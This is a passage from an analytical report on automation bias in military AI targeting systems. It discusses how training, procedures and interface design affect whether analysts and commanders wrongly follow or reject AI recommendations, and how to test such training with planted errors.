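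France's delegate reminded the meeting that the text was not a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had argued in March that states should turn it into a treaty. At a review conference in November, states instead extended the experts' work to 2028 and left them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

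Even a binding version might not cover most decision-support systems. The adopted report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and other technology that can together find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Software that leaves the decision to a person does not fit this definition by itself. But Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording is loose enough to include sensors and analytical software that could feed an autonomous weapon. The same targeting software might therefore be covered in one network and not in another.

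National rules bind armed forces more directly. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, requires the US services to establish and periodically review training for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so that operators and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive sets out how staff should apply the policy. Each government can change its own internal rules without consulting other countries.

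The law of armed conflict binds all militaries, and it bears on automation bias without mentioning it. Commanders must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians and must assess information from all available sources. The International Committee of the Red Cross concludes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that a commander who relies only on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet this obligation. An army that never teaches its officers how to question the software makes such a breach more likely.

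### What armed forces teach

West Point teaches cadets about AI throughout their education. According to the academy's description, which Kahn and colleagues quote, cadets progress from basic concepts to applied work. The researchers surveyed the cadets in the 2024–2025 academic year, when the academy's theme was leadership on a battlefield shared by humans and machines. Cadets also complete basic military training and take courses such as "Introduction to Warfighting".

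Even if this education explains the cadets' low rate of commission errors, nobody yet knows which part of it was responsible. An army that copied only the lessons on AI might leave out the part that helped, which could be practice in making decisions under pressure. A half-day course for serving sergeants would reproduce very little of the cadets' education.

The Israeli military reportedly has standing procedures that encourage critical use of AI, and legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets together. Israeli legal writers also recommend simulations in which commanders learn to judge a system's behaviour and recognise anomalies. Such simulations are closer than lectures are to the training that worked in the process-control experiment, where participants practised with failures. But a description of procedures does not show how many wrong recommendations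 reviewers catch, or how closely units follow the procedures in wartime.

Some training is meant to build staff's confidence in using AI, such as the free training the Pentagon offered when it opened its GenAI.mil chatbot platform to staff in December 2025. That confidence may help them make better use of good advice, but it does not help them recognise when the advice is wrong. An instructor who measured only how many people started using the software would learn nothing about how well they judge its advice.

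### The risk from short courses

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a little AI background changed their answers because of an AI's advice more often than people with almost none. A short familiarisation course could therefore lead soldiers who distrust AI to rely on it too much.

The effect would probably be modest. Switching rises by 4.6 percentage points between no AI background and the peak of the fitted curve. The advice contradicted participants in about half the rounds, so this rise amounts to about 9 more switches per 100 disagreements.

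Whether this does harm depends on how good the trainees are at the task. Suppose that a course makes analysts give way in 9 more of every 100 disagreements but does not improve their judgement of the advice. The system is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. Over 1,000 recommendations, the course would have these effects:

| Analyst's accuracy without advice | Extra mistakes corrected | Extra commission errors | Change in right answers |
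|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 34 | 10 | +24 |
| 77% | 17 | 14 | +3 |
| 90% | 7 | 16 | −9 |

The course would help people who can barely do the task, make little difference to people with the cadets' level of skill, and harm experts. If a cell of experts made a thousand decisions an hour, the pace Army leaders hope to reach with Maven, the course would cause nine more wrong decisions an hour. An average effect that looks small in a survey could therefore matter a lot in a targeting cell.

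The true effect is hard to predict. Few future officers now start with no AI background, since the cadets surveyed in 2025 already averaged 0.41, about where the fitted curve peaks. A course might move them along the flat part of the curve or past it. But a briefing mostly makes people more familiar with AI, and familiarity alone had about twice the effect of the combined index.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias will become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Even if that is true, an army cannot choose when a war starts, so some soldiers would go into it having taken only the short course.

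The evidence is too weak to justify cancelling short courses, which may be the only way to reach Maven's more than 100,000 users. It does support testing a course on a few hundred people before giving it to everyone, and not counting attendance as a qualification to review targets. Experts need the most attention in the test because they have the most to lose from deferring more to AI.

### General knowledge and practice on one system

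Trials in other professions suggest that practice on a specific system works better than general lessons about AI. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when given flawed advice, whereas operators who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. None of these trials directly compared the two kinds of training on the same system, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

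Even close knowledge of a system may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In their case study of Tesla, Kahn and colleagues recount how Jon McNeill, then the company's president, tested its Autopilot driver-assistance software in 2016. He became so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, which he admitted was not a recommended use. McNeill presumably knew far more about Autopilot than an ordinary driver but still stopped watching the road, so a lecture on how it worked would have done little for him.

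The same case study cites research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, including less capable ones. An analyst who moves from a mature satellite-image classifier to a new one for drone video could likewise trust the new one too much. General AI literacy training might help a little, because it teaches that accuracy varies between systems, but showing the analyst twenty of the new classifier's mistakes would probably help more.

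Instructors can only rehearse failures that somebody has already found, so practice cannot prepare personnel for every failure. The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems tend to fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and that an enemy will try to deceive these systems.

A good course would therefore also teach a check that works whatever the cause of the error, such as comparing the recommendation with a source the software did not use. That source has to be independent, unlike the missing identification signal that the Patriot crew in Kuwait took as confirmation of a threat.

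General knowledge may be more useful to commanders who approve recommendations without examining the images themselves. The ICRC describes how software can merge several steps of analysis into one output, leaving the commander to decide only whether to rely on it. Such a commander needs to know what to ask, which a course in operating the software would not teach. The questions include how old the data are, how the system performed in similar terrain, and how many planted errors the analysts caught in their last exercise.

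### Updates and repeated training

One course at the start of a posting is unlikely to be enough, because the software changes. Tesla drivers often received new functions through updates that came with written notes but no examination or certification. In December 2023, after American regulators had linked misuse of Autopilot to fatal crashes, the company recalled two million cars. Its remedy was an update that added more prominent alerts and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received an optional summary but no training, and in April 2024 the regulators opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

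Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, and regular reviews of an organisation's policies as the technology changes. For a military system, this could mean requiring a short requalification after any update that materially changes the pattern of errors. The developers would run the old and new versions on the same set of images, pick out the cases that only the new version gets wrong, and show them to the operators. An hour on these cases would teach experienced users more than repeating the original course.

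Skills also fade without practice. Patriot officers lost some of their ability to keep track of aircraft during 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. It is much less certain how quickly people lose the habit of checking AI advice. An army could find out by testing some graduates of a course after one month, some after three and some after six, and then use the results to decide how often to give refresher training. Without those results, a fixed annual course would be a guess.

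### Training combined with changes to systems and procedures

Training cannot make up for a procedure that leaves no time to use it. At the pace Army leaders want, each analyst would have 72 seconds per decision. Suppose that a full check takes 120 seconds and a quick approval takes 20. If $s$ is the share of recommendations that analysts check fully, then

$$120s + 20(1-s) = 72, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.52$$

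Even a perfectly trained cell could check only about half the recommendations, so procedure should determine which ones are checked, rather than each tired analyst. Commanders could require a full check whenever a strike might harm civilians, when the system's data are old, or when conditions differ from those it was tested in. They could also accept fewer decisions an hour. The ICRC wants armed forces to preserve time for deliberation, and notes that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

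The interface also affects what training can achieve. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs led people to verify the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little AI background. A long technical explanation beside each target could therefore mislead the newest trainees most. Showing them the original image and the date it was taken would give them something to check the output against.

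Research on pilots also suggests that training alone is not enough. Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users. They recommend keeping the design consistent and clearly explaining any changes in new versions to existing users. If red means "enemy" in one military system and "low confidence" in the next, an experienced operator could be slower to notice a problem than a beginner.

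None of Skitka's training reduced omission errors, which is the strongest reason to change the system as well as the course. A procedure could require analysts to search a random sample of the images that the software has not highlighted. If they searched 5% of these images, they would still miss most of the launchers that the software overlooked, but the army could estimate how many there were.

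As Kahn notes, armed forces have more control over their users than companies do. An army can require an analyst to pass a test before using a system, whereas Tesla could not oblige its customers to take a course. However, an army can also order the analyst to work too fast to apply what they learned.

### Assessing a course on both errors

The cadets followed incorrect advice less often than the public did, but it is uncertain whether they also rejected correct advice less often. A low rate of one error does not guarantee a low rate of the other, so instructors should measure both.

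A course assessed only on commission errors could score well by teaching people to reject all of the system's advice. In a hypothetical exercise, analysts disagree with the system 1,000 times, and the system is right in 800 of those cases.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed (of 200) | 36 (18%) | 16 (8%) |
| Right advice rejected (of 800) | 320 (40%) | 560 (70%) |
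| Total wrong answers | 356 | 576 |

The course cuts commission errors by more than half, but the analysts end with 220 more wrong answers because they avoid 20 commission errors and reject 240 more pieces of good advice. The course is therefore worthwhile only if a commission error does more than 12 times as much damage as rejecting good advice. A commander might accept that ratio when the advice is to strike a building that may be full of civilians, but rejecting a correct warning of an incoming missile could be deadlier than acting on a false one. Commanders should decide how to weigh the two errors before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose weights that make the course look successful.

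### How many errors an exercise needs

To find out whether a course works, an army could train a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts now and the other half later, and test both halves in between. The test would work better with errors deliberately planted in the AI's output, because natural errors are rare and often nobody knows the right answer.

Suppose that untrained analysts follow 18% of wrong advice and trained analysts 8%, roughly the adjusted rates for the public and the cadets. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs

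$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.18(1-0.18)+0.08(1-0.08)\big]}{(0.18-0.08)^2} \approx 174$$

trials with wrong advice. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, each group must work through about 1,740 recommendations to meet 174 errors, which would take nearly 35 hours of analysts' time at 72 seconds each. If instructors add enough seeded errors to make 30% of the recommendations wrong, 580 recommendations are enough, and the time falls to less than 12 hours. A weaker course would be much harder to assess. Detecting a fall from 18% to 13% would take about 819 trials with wrong advice in each group.

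These figures assume that every trial is independent, which is too optimistic. Some analysts are more careless than others, so ten errors shown to one person provide less information than one error shown to each of ten people. Kahn and colleagues allowed for this in their regression by grouping each participant's answers. In planning an exercise, the usual correction is to multiply the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wrong recommendations each analyst sees and $\rho$ is the correlation between one analyst's responses. If $\rho$ is 0.1, an invented but plausible value, each group needs the following:

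| Wrong recommendations per analyst | Wrong-advice trials per group | Analysts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 244 | 49 |
| 10 | 331 | 34 |
| 20 | 505 | 26 |
| 40 | 853 | 22 |

Doubling the number of errors each analyst sees from 20 to 40 reduces the number of analysts needed by only four, and no number of errors would allow a group smaller than 18. An army that wants a reliable answer should recruit more analysts rather than give a few of them a very long test. Two groups of 26 would be feasible for most large headquarters. If 30% of the advice is wrong, each analyst would need to see about 67 recommendations to encounter 20 errors, which would take about 80 minutes.

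An exercise of this size would still be too small to measure algorithm aversion well. About 47 of the 67 recommendations each analyst receives would be right, and an analyst with 90% accuracy would need correcting in only about five of those 47 cases. The whole group would have about 122 cases in which good advice could correct a mistake, but detecting a fall in aversion from 50% to 40% takes about 385 cases, even if the cases are independent. Harder images would help, because analysts would make more mistakes for the software to correct.

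Heavy seeding also makes analysts more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, so the exercise may underestimate how many errors they would miss. They may stay suspicious when they return to a system that is wrong only once in a hundred times, and reject its good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling analysts afterwards which errors were planted and how often the real system fails. They could also give some analysts a longer exercise in which errors are rare, to see how much their performance drops.

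Instructors should plant errors in recorded material rather than in live operations. Maven passes approved strike requests to firing units, so a planted target that an analyst missed could lead to a real strike.
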